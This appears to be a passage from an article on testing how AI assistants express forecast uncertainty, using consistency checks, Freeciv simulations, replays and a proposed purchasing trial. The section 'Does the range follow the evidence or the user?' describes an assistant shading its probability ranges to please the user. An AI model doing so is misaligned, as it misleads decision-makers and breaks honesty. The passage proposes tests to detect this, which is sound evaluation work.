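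Among models from 2024, the more consistent ones had better Brier scores once the questions resolved. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules about conditional probabilities, but there was little correlation for other rules. When Paleka and colleagues automatically repaired a model's inconsistencies, however, its forecasts did not become more accurate. Consistency seems to be a sign of good forecasting rather than a cause of it, so training a model to be consistent would make the consistency test less informative.

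Similar rules apply to the ends of ranges. Satisfying these rules proves little by itself, because a model with a consistent but badly mistaken theory of how the infection spreads could satisfy them all.

Simulated worlds allow a stronger test because the tester can find out what happens. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast its state at later turns, up to turn 270. The researchers then continued the game and scored nearly 7,000 questions straight away. They could also change one thing in a saved game, such as a civilisation's form of government, and score forecasts about the consequences.

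Simulation also makes disasters common enough to study. Lee and colleagues describe a related analysis of treasury levels that a model gave a 10% chance of falling short. About half of the treasuries fell short late in the games.

Alexander points out that a tester who replays a game many times can see the whole distribution of outcomes. Lee and colleagues propose, as future work, scoring forecasts against that distribution. If an event happens in 120 of 1,000 replays, the right forecast is about 12%, so a tester can grade a single forecast without waiting for hundreds of others.

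Replays could also solve the main difficulty in testing ranges, which is that nobody knows the right one. Suppose a tester builds three versions of a simulated epidemic, one for each of the hospital teams' assumptions, and replays each a thousand times. If outbreaks occur in 3%, 8% and 25% of the three versions' replays, and the assistant can't tell from its evidence which version is running, it should report 3% to 25%. Reporting 10% to 14% would be overconfident, and reporting 0% to 100% would be evasive.

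A pass would show that the assistant can recognise the limits of its evidence in a world with simple, fixed rules, but it might not do as well in the real world. Models' scores in Freeciv correlated at only 0.43 with their scores on ForecastBench's questions from real data series.

### Does the range follow the evidence or the user?

An assistant can do well on all these tests and still tell users what they want to hear, because test questions rarely mention what anyone wants. To check for this, a tester can ask the same question in three versions. In one, the user is a finance director who hopes to save the $1 million. In another, the user runs infection control and has wanted a stockpile for years. The third mentions no preference. The assistant should give the same estimate and range in all three.

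Answers vary from run to run, so the tester needs to repeat each version. If single estimates have a standard deviation of 2 points, 50 runs of each version are enough to detect a shift of a little over 1 point. The tester should also read the text, since an assistant could give everyone "3% to 25%" but discuss only the 3% with the finance director. The user's tone may matter too, since Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a study in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the user sounded anxious.

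The same test can continue into a second turn. The assistant should keep its forecast if the finance director replies "that seems high to me" without giving a reason, but revise it if the reply includes new laboratory results on local immunity.

Another test is to remove evidence and see whether the range widens. The tester has to choose the evidence carefully, because removing the team that said 25% should make the hospital's range narrower. Records of comparable hospitals are safer material. The tester can keep the outbreak rate at 12% and change only the number of records:

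| Records shown to the assistant | 95% confidence interval from the records alone |
|---|---|
| 120 outbreaks in 1,000 hospital-years | 10% to 14% |
| 12 outbreaks in 100 hospital-years | 7% to 20% |
| 3 outbreaks in 25 hospital-years | 4% to 30% |

An assistant with other relevant knowledge could reasonably give somewhat narrower ranges than these. But if it gives roughly the same range in all three cases, its ranges don't depend on how much evidence it has.

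### A trial of the three formats

Neither these tests nor any existing user experiment shows which of the three formats leads to better decisions. A trial could show this by randomly assigning people who buy supplies for hospitals to receive a single forecast, a range or a set of scenarios. Each person would make 20 purchases in a simulated epidemic, with a bonus that depends on the cost of their choices.

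Researchers could score all of those choices in the simulation, which Sarma and colleagues could not do in the alpaca task. If researchers control the simulation, they know which team's assumptions hold in each case, and they can average the cost of a purchase over many replays so that luck has little effect.

Prices should vary so that the threshold is sometimes below all the forecasts, sometimes above them and sometimes between them. When it is outside the range, every format points to the same choice, so any difference between the groups would mean a format had confused people. Some cases should contain poor forecasts, to measure overreliance. Participants should also be able to pay for more surveillance, because one supposed benefit of a spread is showing people when more information is worth buying.

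The trial would have to be fairly large. If 60% of choices are good under one format and 65% under another, researchers need about 1,470 independent choices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so they aren't independent. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the trial would need about 210 people in each group.

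The average result would also depend on how often the researchers choose to have each team be right. If the new strain takes hold in most of the simulated epidemics, any format that frightens people into buying will look good. The researchers should therefore report costs separately for the epidemics in which each team was right. If the scenarios save money only when the 25% team is right and waste it otherwise, they have made people more cautious without helping them tell the cases apart.
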